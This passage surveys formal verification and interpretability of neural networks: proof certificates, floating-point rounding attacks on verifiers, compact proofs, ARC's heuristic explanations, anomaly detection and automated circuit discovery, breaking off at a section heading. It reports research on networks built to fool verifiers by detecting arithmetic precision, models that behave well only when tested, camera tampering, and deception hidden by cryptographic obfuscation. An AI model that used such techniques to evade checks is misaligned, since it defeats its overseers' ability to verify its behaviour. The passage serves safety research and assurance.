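In general, the certificate is a tree of cases. For each final case, it lists a multiplier for each inequality so that the multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker goes through the tree and does the sums, so it never has to choose a split or find a multiplier.

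These proofs can be very long. Isac and colleagues point out that a method that always produced short proofs would settle whether NP = coNP, a major open problem in complexity theory, and that such a method may be impossible. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues propose proving the property for a smaller, simplified network, and also proving that this network allows for everything the original can do. They describe this as work in progress.

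Marabou's checker was written in C++ and used rounded arithmetic, so it raised the same doubts as the verifier. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) set the goal of exact arithmetic. A later paper from the project, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and includes a machine-checked proof of Farkas' lemma. With a checker like this, people no longer have to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal.

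### Rounding errors

A perfect proof can still be about the wrong calculation. Verifiers generally reason about a network as if it used exact numbers, but computers round. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. So

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

although both are equal to 1 in exact arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They developed an efficient search for images that violate properties the verifier had reported as proved. They concluded that a verifier that ignores rounding offers no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or networks.

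Many later verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this isn't enough, because the deployed network rounds too, and the order of its operations can vary between machines. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. A neuron that computes the sum above could act as such a detector, since it would be on in one environment and off in another. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The exact checker for Marabou would not help, because it would correctly confirm a proof about exact numbers, while the deployed network uses rounded ones.

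As with compiler faults, the main danger is a hostile producer, who can design a network in which a rounding error turns a safe output into a dangerous one. Jia and Rinard suggest that verifiers model the deployed arithmetic precisely, or that developers use networks that calculate with whole numbers. Work on the problem continues, for instance in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Because of these rounding errors, a certificate should name the network's weights and the hardware and software on which it will run.

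Rounding causes problems even in the competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the specification only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region. If its output misses the forbidden set by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't count against another tool's proof.

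### How hard it is to find a circuit

Faster computers will help verifiers, but there are theoretical limits to how much they can help find circuits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies feed-forward networks, with single neurons as components. It proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the network on one particular input. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, since it takes one run of the circuit and one of the network, but no known method finds such a circuit efficiently in every case.

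Requiring the circuit to match the network on every input makes the problem harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit is difficult, because it means showing that the two don't differ on any input. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail on other inputs.

The problem is also hard for shallow networks, and under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. For a single input, people can efficiently find a quasi-minimal circuit, which works but would break without one particular neuron. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so if people remove neurons in a fixed order, one of the removals must break the circuit. A binary search finds such a removal in about 20 checks for a network with a million components. The greedy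 search would need a million checks, and repeating it until the circuit is locally minimal could take hundreds of billions. But a quasi-minimal circuit may contain any number of useless neurons, as the full set of six does in the toy network.

These results all concern the worst case. SAT is also NP-complete, yet researchers used SAT solvers to settle the question about Pythagorean triples. Adolfi and colleagues note that the single-input problem can be translated for such solvers, but the every-input version can't. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Transformers contain feed-forward blocks, so the results also apply to neuron-level circuits in language models. Researchers can reduce the number of components by treating whole attention heads as units, but this makes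 the explanation coarser.

Assurance doesn't require the smallest circuit, so a person or an AI model could propose any circuit and have a verifier check it. For a large model, checking is then the bottleneck, because the verifier uses only the weights and not the proposer's understanding of how the network works.

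## Compact proofs from an understanding of the weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether a proof about a network could be shortened by understanding the network's algorithm, which verifiers don't use. They introduced the *compact proof*, which proves a bound on a model's performance in far fewer steps than running the model on every input would take. A compact proof covers every input that the task allows, whereas the guarantees for the circuits that Hadad and colleagues certified cover regions around particular inputs.

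The theorem has the form

average score of the model over all inputs ≥ b

The average is weighted by the probability of each input, and the score can be any formally defined measure of performance. In Gross and colleagues' experiments, all inputs are equally likely and the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so b is a lower bound on accuracy.

The proof has two parts. One is a program, C, that computes a number from the model's weights. The other is a general argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. To prove a bound for a particular model, someone runs C on its weights and records every step. The general argument is short compared with this record, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

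Some proofs of this kind involve no understanding. C could output 0 without looking at the weights, which is a valid but useless bound. It could also run the model on every input and count the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. An explanation of the model is useful if it leads to a good bound with much less computation.

C uses the explanation to simplify the model's calculation, and assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. Ordinary patching, by contrast, may use values that happen to be harmless. Because C assumes the worst case, a wrong explanation makes the bound lower rather than the theorem false.

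### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no feed-forward block, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to try them all, and the models are right on 99.92% of them on average.

The algorithm they learned is simple. The head's attention score for a number rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number. A transformer exponentiates these scores to get each number's share of attention, so 41 gets e^1.24, or about 3.4, times as much attention as 40. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their shares. Given 12, 41, 7 and 40, it puts about 77% of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40, so the model outputs 41.

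Close cases are harder to prove. With one 41 and three 40s, 41 gets only 53% of the attention. By the average figures for these models, its output score then leads by about 1.5. The last number in the sequence also affects the output without passing through the head, typically by about 2.5. Because this effect can be larger than the lead, a proof can't ignore it, even though it makes almost no difference to the model's accuracy.

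The first shortcut, which Gross and colleagues call the cubic proof, relies only on the fact that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The head's output is a weighted average, and an average can't be worse than its worst member, so C only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover 12, 41, 7, 40, it checks sequences that contain 41, end in 40 and include at most one other number, either 12 or 7. If the model outputs 41 for all of these, it must also output 41 for the original. The number of cases is now on the order of 64^3 instead of 64^4, and C can work out most of what it needs in advance.

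Sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that a number's attention score depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. C can then group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst copying behaviour among them. C also bounds different parts of the model separately, which is quicker but loses information. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes 10 − y + z, where y is 0 or 10 and z is −0.1 or 0.1. The total is never below 9.9. But if C takes the worst case of each part separately, it uses y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, and gets −0.1. Moving the predictable piece, 10 − y, into the first part fixes this. The first part is then always 10, the second is at least −0.1, and C gets 9.9.

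Gross and colleagues define a proof's *unexplained dimensionality* to measure how much understanding the proof uses. This is how many numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right. The brute-force proof treats the model as a table with 64 output scores for each of 64^4 inputs, or 64^5 = 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof uses the way the model's parts fit together, so it needs only a table for each part, the largest of which are 64 by 64.

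| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the predictable piece | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention table | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The reduction in operations is far larger for longer sequences. With twenty numbers instead of four, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, or about 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3, while the cubic proof establishes 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

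Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, the shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues also could not shorten the parts of a proof that dealt with something they didn't understand. For example, they couldn't bound the copying step with little computation, because they didn't know how the weights implement it so compactly. They learned from some short proofs that the last number's direct contribution hardly depends on what that number is, since the bound barely changed when they replaced the contribution with its average over all possible last numbers. These are modest findings from one toy task, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they gained no qualitatively new insights from the proofs.

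In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a 2025 interview for the podcast AXRP, Filan objected that average accuracy is the wrong measure for someone who fears rare disasters. Even the cubic proof leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences unaccounted for. Gross replied that these proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each, so it is easy to give dangerous cases more weight or to require that no input fails. Either change might make the bounds much worse.

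### Who has to understand the network

Someone who checks a compact proof has to confirm the general argument and the arithmetic but, unlike the reader of a human-readable explanation, doesn't need to understand the particular model. Whoever writes C does need to understand it. Without knowing which parts of the calculation matter, they would have to assume the worst about all of them, and the bound would fall to nearly zero. Gross told Filan that finding proofs of a reasonable size is in some sense "understanding-complete".

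People still need to read the general argument, but only once, because it doesn't depend on particular weights. For the same reason, Gross and colleagues could reuse their proof strategies on all 151 models and on another 604 that they trained on variants of the task. They wrote the argument on paper, though Gross says that a proof assistant could check it. The argument is about exact numbers, while C and the models use rounded ones, and they left that gap for later work.

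The method doesn't require a human to write the proof. Gross sees proofs as a target for AI systems that interpret other networks. OpenAI once had a language model write a label for every neuron in another model, and Gross points out how hard it is to tell whether such labels are right. A proof is easier to grade, by its length and by how close its bound is to the true performance, neither of which persuasive writing can improve.

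Claude's formal version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that AI systems can now write enormous formal arguments. A compact proof is a different challenge because it has to be short compared with running the model on every input. Sharkey and colleagues define a kind of understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict what the network will do. An AI system that can find a compact proof has this understanding, but the people who rely on the proof may not have it.

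Filan worried about reading an AI-written proof and feeling "unenlightened at the end of it". Gross replied that a short proof would at least show that a short explanation exists. The remaining problem would be to translate the mathematics into terms a person can grasp. It would help if the proof separated the idealised algorithm from the argument that the real network follows it. Gross is optimistic about this, but nobody has shown that it works for a large model.

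### Small errors with a large worst case

The main obstacle already appears in the model that finds the largest of four numbers. Its attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is very nearly a single pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one.

To save computation, Gross and colleagues tried to avoid multiplying the matrices. They approximated each matrix separately by its main pattern and put a limit on what was left over. Each leftover was small, but when they assumed the leftovers combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

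For example, if 10,000 errors are each either +0.01 or −0.01 and the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1 in size. If all the signs agree, the total is 100 in size. Someone who knows only the size of each error has to allow for 100. In a network with many layers, each layer can magnify the excess from the previous one.

Filan asked why the proof couldn't simply multiply the matrices. Gross agreed that this would be feasible, even in large networks. But most networks have non-linear steps such as ReLUs between the matrices, and the proof would have to consider every way those steps might interact. Gross compared the task to explaining how a person grows. A full proof would also have to show that no molecule in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses. Researchers who look for circuits spend little time on that half of the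 problem.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why the errors in a network fail to add up. This would limit AI proof writers as much as human ones, because there would be no short proof to find.

Developers could change the network instead. In the interview, Gross described projects to fine-tune networks to remove the irrelevant noise. Some noise comes from circuits that are useful elsewhere, so removing it would damage the network. In those cases, Gross would try to replace components that avoid interference only by chance with systematically arranged ones, so that a proof can bound the interference with little computation. Researchers can also give up the guarantee and estimate the errors, which is the idea behind heuristic explanations.

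### Testing explanations that people had already accepted

Compact proofs can also show that people understand a network less well than they thought. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that combine rearrangements. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

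Researchers had already published two explanations of such networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) presents four lines of evidence that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued for a different algorithm, in which neurons respond to whole families of rearrangements. Wu and colleagues found that both groups had noticed real patterns in the weights, but neither had fully explained how the neurons combine to give the answer. They proposed a more detailed explanation that accounts for both sets of observations.

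Their checker takes the weights and a description of the explanation, which labels each neuron with its supposed role. Its bound must be valid whatever description it receives, so a false description can't raise a model's score above the truth. It works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the idealised network's score for the right answer beats its score for any other.
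3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3. The real network must be right on all of these.

If the new explanation is right, the idealised network has the same lead on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, so the checker has to run it only once in step 2.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The checker took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but for about half it proved nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not match the explanation, for instance because some of the expected neurons were missing.

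A checker based on the explanation from Stander and colleagues gave a bound of 0% for every network. The explanation could still be right, because Wu and colleagues may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a proof. But when they repeated Stander and colleagues' patching-style experiments on a network to which the explanation can't apply, the results again seemed to support it. The experiments therefore couldn't distinguish a network that fits the explanation from one that doesn't. This is a point in favour of machine checking for assurance, because people had found the earlier accounts convincing enough to publish.

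In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) dealt with the non-linear steps that the first study had avoided. Their networks add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had worked out most of the algorithm, which places the numbers around a circle and adds angles, but they had described the feed-forward block only by listing its outputs for all inputs.

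Yip and colleagues found that the block approximates an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the rectangles together roughly fill the area. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the integral is

⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where k sets how fast the numbers go round the circle. This is largest when c is the right answer. With this explanation, they could limit the block's error by looking at each weight about once, without trying any inputs.

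In their main model, the proved limit on the error was between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, depending on k, while the real error was only 3% to 5%. A limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real. The gap is large because rectangles that are too big in one place make up for others that are too small, and Yip and colleagues had no computationally efficient way to account for this. Gross told Filan that whenever a proof was hard to shorten, a closer look revealed something the researchers had not understood.

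### Language models

All these proofs needed people to work out an argument by hand for each kind of task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) presents a general recipe. A *crosscoder* is a separate network that researchers train to describe a model's activations at many layers at once, using a few active features from a long list. The proof starts by assuming that this description is exact, and then limits how far the real activations can drift from it:

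error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in this layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply a difference in its input. If K were 2 in each of 20 layers, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to more than 1,000.

Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. The recipe treats the strongest feature at each neuron separately and counts the rest as error. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature made up only 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder to concentrate on one feature per neuron raised this to 60%, and it still described the activations almost as well. The bounds are informative for a single feed-forward layer but not yet for the whole model.

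In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) also work one layer at a time, but with a neural-network verifier. They prove a limit on how far a layer of a language model can differ from its interpretable stand-in when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Retraining a stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 with verification in mind reduced this limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

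Gross does not expect compact proofs about large models in the form companies deploy. At most, a proof might run the model on all but a few inputs that are almost identical to others. Where the stakes justify the cost, developers could retrain a model to match a partial explanation of it, and Gross sees no fundamental obstacle to proofs about the retrained model.

Gross also doesn't think the theorem has to define safety perfectly. It could state that a second AI model would judge every output safe. That is a weak property, but people could learn from a short enough proof which mechanisms make the outputs look safe, and judge whether those mechanisms are the right ones. Filan said this made short proofs seem so powerful that he was more pessimistic about getting them, and Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

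To guarantee behaviour, Gross would rather prove things about an AI system's output than about the system itself. A model could write an ordinary program for a critical task and a proof that the program is safe, as in proof-carrying code. At the time of the interview, Gross was co-founding a startup to automate such proofs. Filan pointed out that some important jobs, such as landing aircraft, still involve people because nobody has written a program that does them well enough. For these, Gross suggests first simplifying the AI system and learning how it works, then having an AI model write a new version that follows the same principles but is easier to verify. The proof would not cover the original network.

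## Heuristic explanations that no person needs to read

A compact proof has to assume the worst about every small error, which makes its bounds nearly useless for large networks. ARC supported the research by Gross and colleagues, but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It is looking instead for *heuristic explanations*, which are formal arguments that yield an estimate of a network's behaviour, open to revision when someone points out something the argument missed.

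Nobody would have to understand heuristic explanations. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm called an estimator would take it as input and calculate, for example, how often the network produces a dangerous output.

### Independent until someone shows otherwise

ARC gives up on proof mainly because it is hard to prove that structure is absent. About a tenth of the decimal digits of π should be 0, since nothing seems to favour any digit, but in 2024 ARC listed this among the claims that mathematicians considered out of reach of proof. The same difficulty arises in neural networks. In one image classifier, a neuron that detects curves feeds a later one that does the same. To prove what the later neuron does, someone would have to rule out every combination of other neurons that could cancel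 the signal. Researchers who study circuits usually assume nothing cancels it unless they find something that does.

ARC wants to turn this habit into a formal method. Its starting point is the *presumption of independence*, which means treating two things as unrelated until an argument connects them, and then revising the estimate. Take the whole numbers from 1 to 1,200. A quarter of them are divisible by 4 and a sixth are divisible by 6. The default estimate of how many are divisible by both is

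1,200 × 1/4 × 1/6 = 50

Then someone points out that every number divisible by 4 or by 6 is even. Half of the 600 even numbers are divisible by 4 and a third are divisible by 6, so the revised estimate is

600 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 100

This happens to be exactly right. The calculation doesn't prove it, however, because it still assumes that nothing else connects the two properties.

ARC's Michael Winer gives a harder example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account of the programme. Some numbers have an even number of prime factors and others an odd number (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). If an estimator assumes that both kinds are equally common and that each number's kind is independent of the others', it predicts that the two kinds almost balance among the numbers up to 2^30. When Winer wrote, mathematicians had proved the first assumption, and the second would follow from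 the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open.

Estimating errors instead of bounding them can also give much more accurate answers. For the small transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, ARC reports that a heuristic explanation with roughly the same structure as the cubic proof came much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proof's bound did.

### Surprise accounting

ARC scores explanations by *surprise accounting*:

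total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a fair coin toss. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. A lower total means a better explanation. The surprise of the explanation counts how many things in it had to work out for no apparent reason, which penalises long lists of special cases.

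ARC applies this to its circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, which outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pairing of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

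Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss. An OR gate with two independent, evenly balanced inputs gives TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noticing the final OR gate lowers the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates make the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree. If the AND and OR gates were random, the correlation between the halves would be −0.125, which raises the probability of TRUE to

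0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125

This saves about 15 bits, but describing the pattern takes 15 bits, so the total hardly changes. The pattern becomes useful once someone also notices that the AND and OR gates are paired, because the two observations together imply that the halves always disagree, which leaves no surprise.

In this case the best explanation is also a proof, made up of the same 23 observations as before. The best explanation isn't always a proof, though. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, the best available explanation may be to treat the output as random.

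### Rare failures and unusual reasons

ARC's main intended use is to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in tests. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that calls an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

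Estimating this directly would take about 10^18 random inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate, even if nobody had ever seen the failure.

Another proposed use is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which means flagging behaviour that looks good for an unusual reason. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and its owners judge it by a camera image. Normally the image shows a diamond because the diamond is there. ARC would find an explanation of the good images in ordinary cases, then use only that explanation to predict the image in a new case. If the predicted image shows no diamond but the actual image does, something else produced the actual image, perhaps a tampered camera. Winer writes that nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly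 put it aside for now.

### Competing with random sampling

Until 2025, ARC had no particular benchmark for judging whether its estimates were good enough. It now compares them with random sampling. If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is

variance of the network's output ÷ N

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that an estimator can do at least as well as sampling, with about the same computation, if it has a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. It also can't just state the answer, because the estimator must use the same explanation for many randomly chosen questions.

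The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs, the default estimate for its output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate its average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give only 100/2^n until it received an explanation of why the other outputs should also be 1. This precaution is sensible for a model that might behave well only when it is being tested.

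ARC's most developed result concerns feed-forward networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate such a network's average output without running it on any input in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They carry statistics from layer to layer, including each neuron's average, how much it varies and how groups of neurons vary together. For example, when the input to a single ReLU follows the standard bell curve, a formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples would typically give an answer off by about 0.006.

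Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of any fixed depth with n neurons per layer, the method takes about n times less computation than sampling when the required error is small enough. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks of 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

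The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of a network, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. Sampling with that many runs would have only about a 1% chance of producing such an event. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the method is often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

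*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, and invites the public to improve them in a contest for which AIcrowd, ARC's partner, lists $100,000 in prizes. ARC expected the best entries to avoid sampling entirely, but two early entries relied on it. The networks in the contest's first phase had 32 layers, and *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes an entry that used sampling for the first 31. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026) describes a team that spent most of its effort on an analytic method before concluding that this was the wrong approach. The team's improved form of sampling scored 2.2 times better than ordinary sampling with the same computation. Though they are only two entries from an early phase, they suggest that a mechanistic method for deep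 networks will need new ideas, even when the weights are random.

A network with random weights also does nothing useful. Training creates specific relations among many neurons, which the summaries leave out. ARC hopes to use an explanation to identify which relations to track, and an algorithm to update the explanation after every training step. It compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and these updates to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder. People wrote the heuristic explanation of the largest-of-four model specifically for that model. Winer concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem that requires finding structure and using it in an estimator, and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

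### What a checker can confirm

A program can check that an estimate follows from an explanation by repeating the arithmetic, and it can confirm simple claims, such as that the final gate is an OR. But it can't confirm that the explanation includes every relevant connection. If the explanation treats the three conditions for a catastrophe as independent when they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, even though every step of the calculation is correct.

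Heuristic explanations have a serious weakness for assurance, because an omission can make a dangerous system look safe. In a compact proof, overlooking structure makes the bound worse, but the bound remains true. The trusted base for a heuristic explanation therefore has to include the search for structure.

Surprise accounting offers a partial test of whether the search was thorough. ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. However, surprise accounting measures how well an explanation accounts for known behaviour, so a failure that nobody has seen adds nothing to the total.

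The producer of the explanation also matters more than in proof-carrying code. Suppose a training program tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. An algorithm that monitors the search can report that the result is a fluke, but has no short proof of this. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC therefore lets the estimator accept such claims without proof. Making them checkable could multiply the running time by the size of the network, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical. A regulator would then have to trust both the program that wrote the explanation and the training record it used.

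### Can everything in a network be explained?

ARC's blog directs readers to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about obstacles to ARC's plans. Matolcsi worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and the reasons for that lie in American history, not in the weights. Such facts have to be included in an explanation as assumptions, without further argument. But if "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to" could also be an assumption, the explanation would not help detect deception.

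A search that rewards deeper explanations might never reach the parts of a model that could hide deception. For example, if the model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, the search might use up its resources rediscovering gravity. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide what needs explaining, and put the chance that the full plan would work at roughly zero. Others at ARC usually put it at 10–20%.

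ARC has since taken the bolder position that everything a network computes has an explanation, and that only facts about the outside world may go unexplained. For instance, an estimator should be able to predict how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning more accurately than someone could by playing out games. Explanations should also use the simplest facts available. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it shouldn't be treated as a basic fact. Winer adds that sampling is acceptable for learning about the world, such as how often people ask for homework help, because nobody has optimised the world to fool the people studying it (unless someone has tampered with the data). The new position answers the objection in principle and makes the programme easier to test, but it commits ARC to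 explaining far more.

Another researcher, who spent about three months at ARC, objected that logic and statistics were separate subjects that no single theory of explanation could combine, but later withdrew the objection. A circuit might always output 0 for a logical reason, such as that it searches for counterexamples to a true theorem, or for a statistical one, such as that it acts like a random function that had very little chance of giving any other output. A theory of why circuits behave surprisingly would need both kinds of reason.

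The same critic still doubts that heuristic explanations can handle deception that relies on cryptography. Winer acknowledges the underlying problem. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what the program outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless.

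ARC proposes building the explanation during training, as each piece of structure appears. It hopes this would take no more computation than the training itself, so the total computation would at most double. But companies often make new systems by training an older model further. If nobody built an explanation while the older model was learning, the company might have to train a new model from scratch.

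## Automated circuit discovery and AI agents that read circuits

Compact proofs and heuristic explanations both require someone to find structure in the network first. Ordinary programs now do much of the search for circuits, and researchers have begun asking AI models to explain what those programs find.

### ACDC and its faster successors

The language model GPT-2 Small completes the year in "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or more. To find the circuit for this behaviour, researchers wrote many such prompts and paired them with altered prompts that allow almost any ending. They then patched the model one connection at a time, changing what one component receives from another without directly changing what any other component receives. Barez and colleagues call this path patching.

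Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. A person still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and how finely to divide the model into components. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

1. Start with every connection in the circuit.
2. Go to the unvisited component nearest the output.
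3. Patch one of the connections into it with the value from the altered prompt, and measure how far the predictions now are from those of the full model.
4. If that distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Do the same for the component's other incoming connections, then return to step 2.

The distance is the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is 0 when they are identical. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

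For the year-completion task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which people had already found by hand. But on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly when it patched in values from other inputs, though it recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. In one case, the order in which it tested connections also affected the result. This can happen when two connections carry the same information. ACDC can remove the first one it tests without harm because the other makes up for it. The other then looks essential, so the finished circuit contains only that one.

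ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (altered value − normal value) × slope

The slope is how fast the model's score on the task changes as the connection's value moves away from normal. A single backward pass, the calculation developers use to train networks, gives the slopes for all connections. The method, called edge attribution patching (EAP), therefore needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. It then keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects.

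EAP's estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly with the connection's value. Suppose the score is 4v − v², where v is the connection's value, normally 0 but 2 on the altered prompt. The slope at 0 is 4, so the estimated effect is 2 × 4 = 8, but the true effect is 8 − 4 = 4. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates were typically about twice the true effects and agreed only weakly with real patching (R² = 0.27). Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP's circuits were closer than ACDC's to the ones people had found.

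A later version, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two values. In the example, the slope falls steadily from 4 to 0, so its average is 2 and the estimate is close to the true value of 4. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) offers thirteen discovery methods in one software library and recommends EAP-IG as the default.

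All these methods return a list of components or connections, usually with a score for each. The list shows a reader where to look in the network but not what happens there. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls the lack of any interpretation the methods' major downside.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

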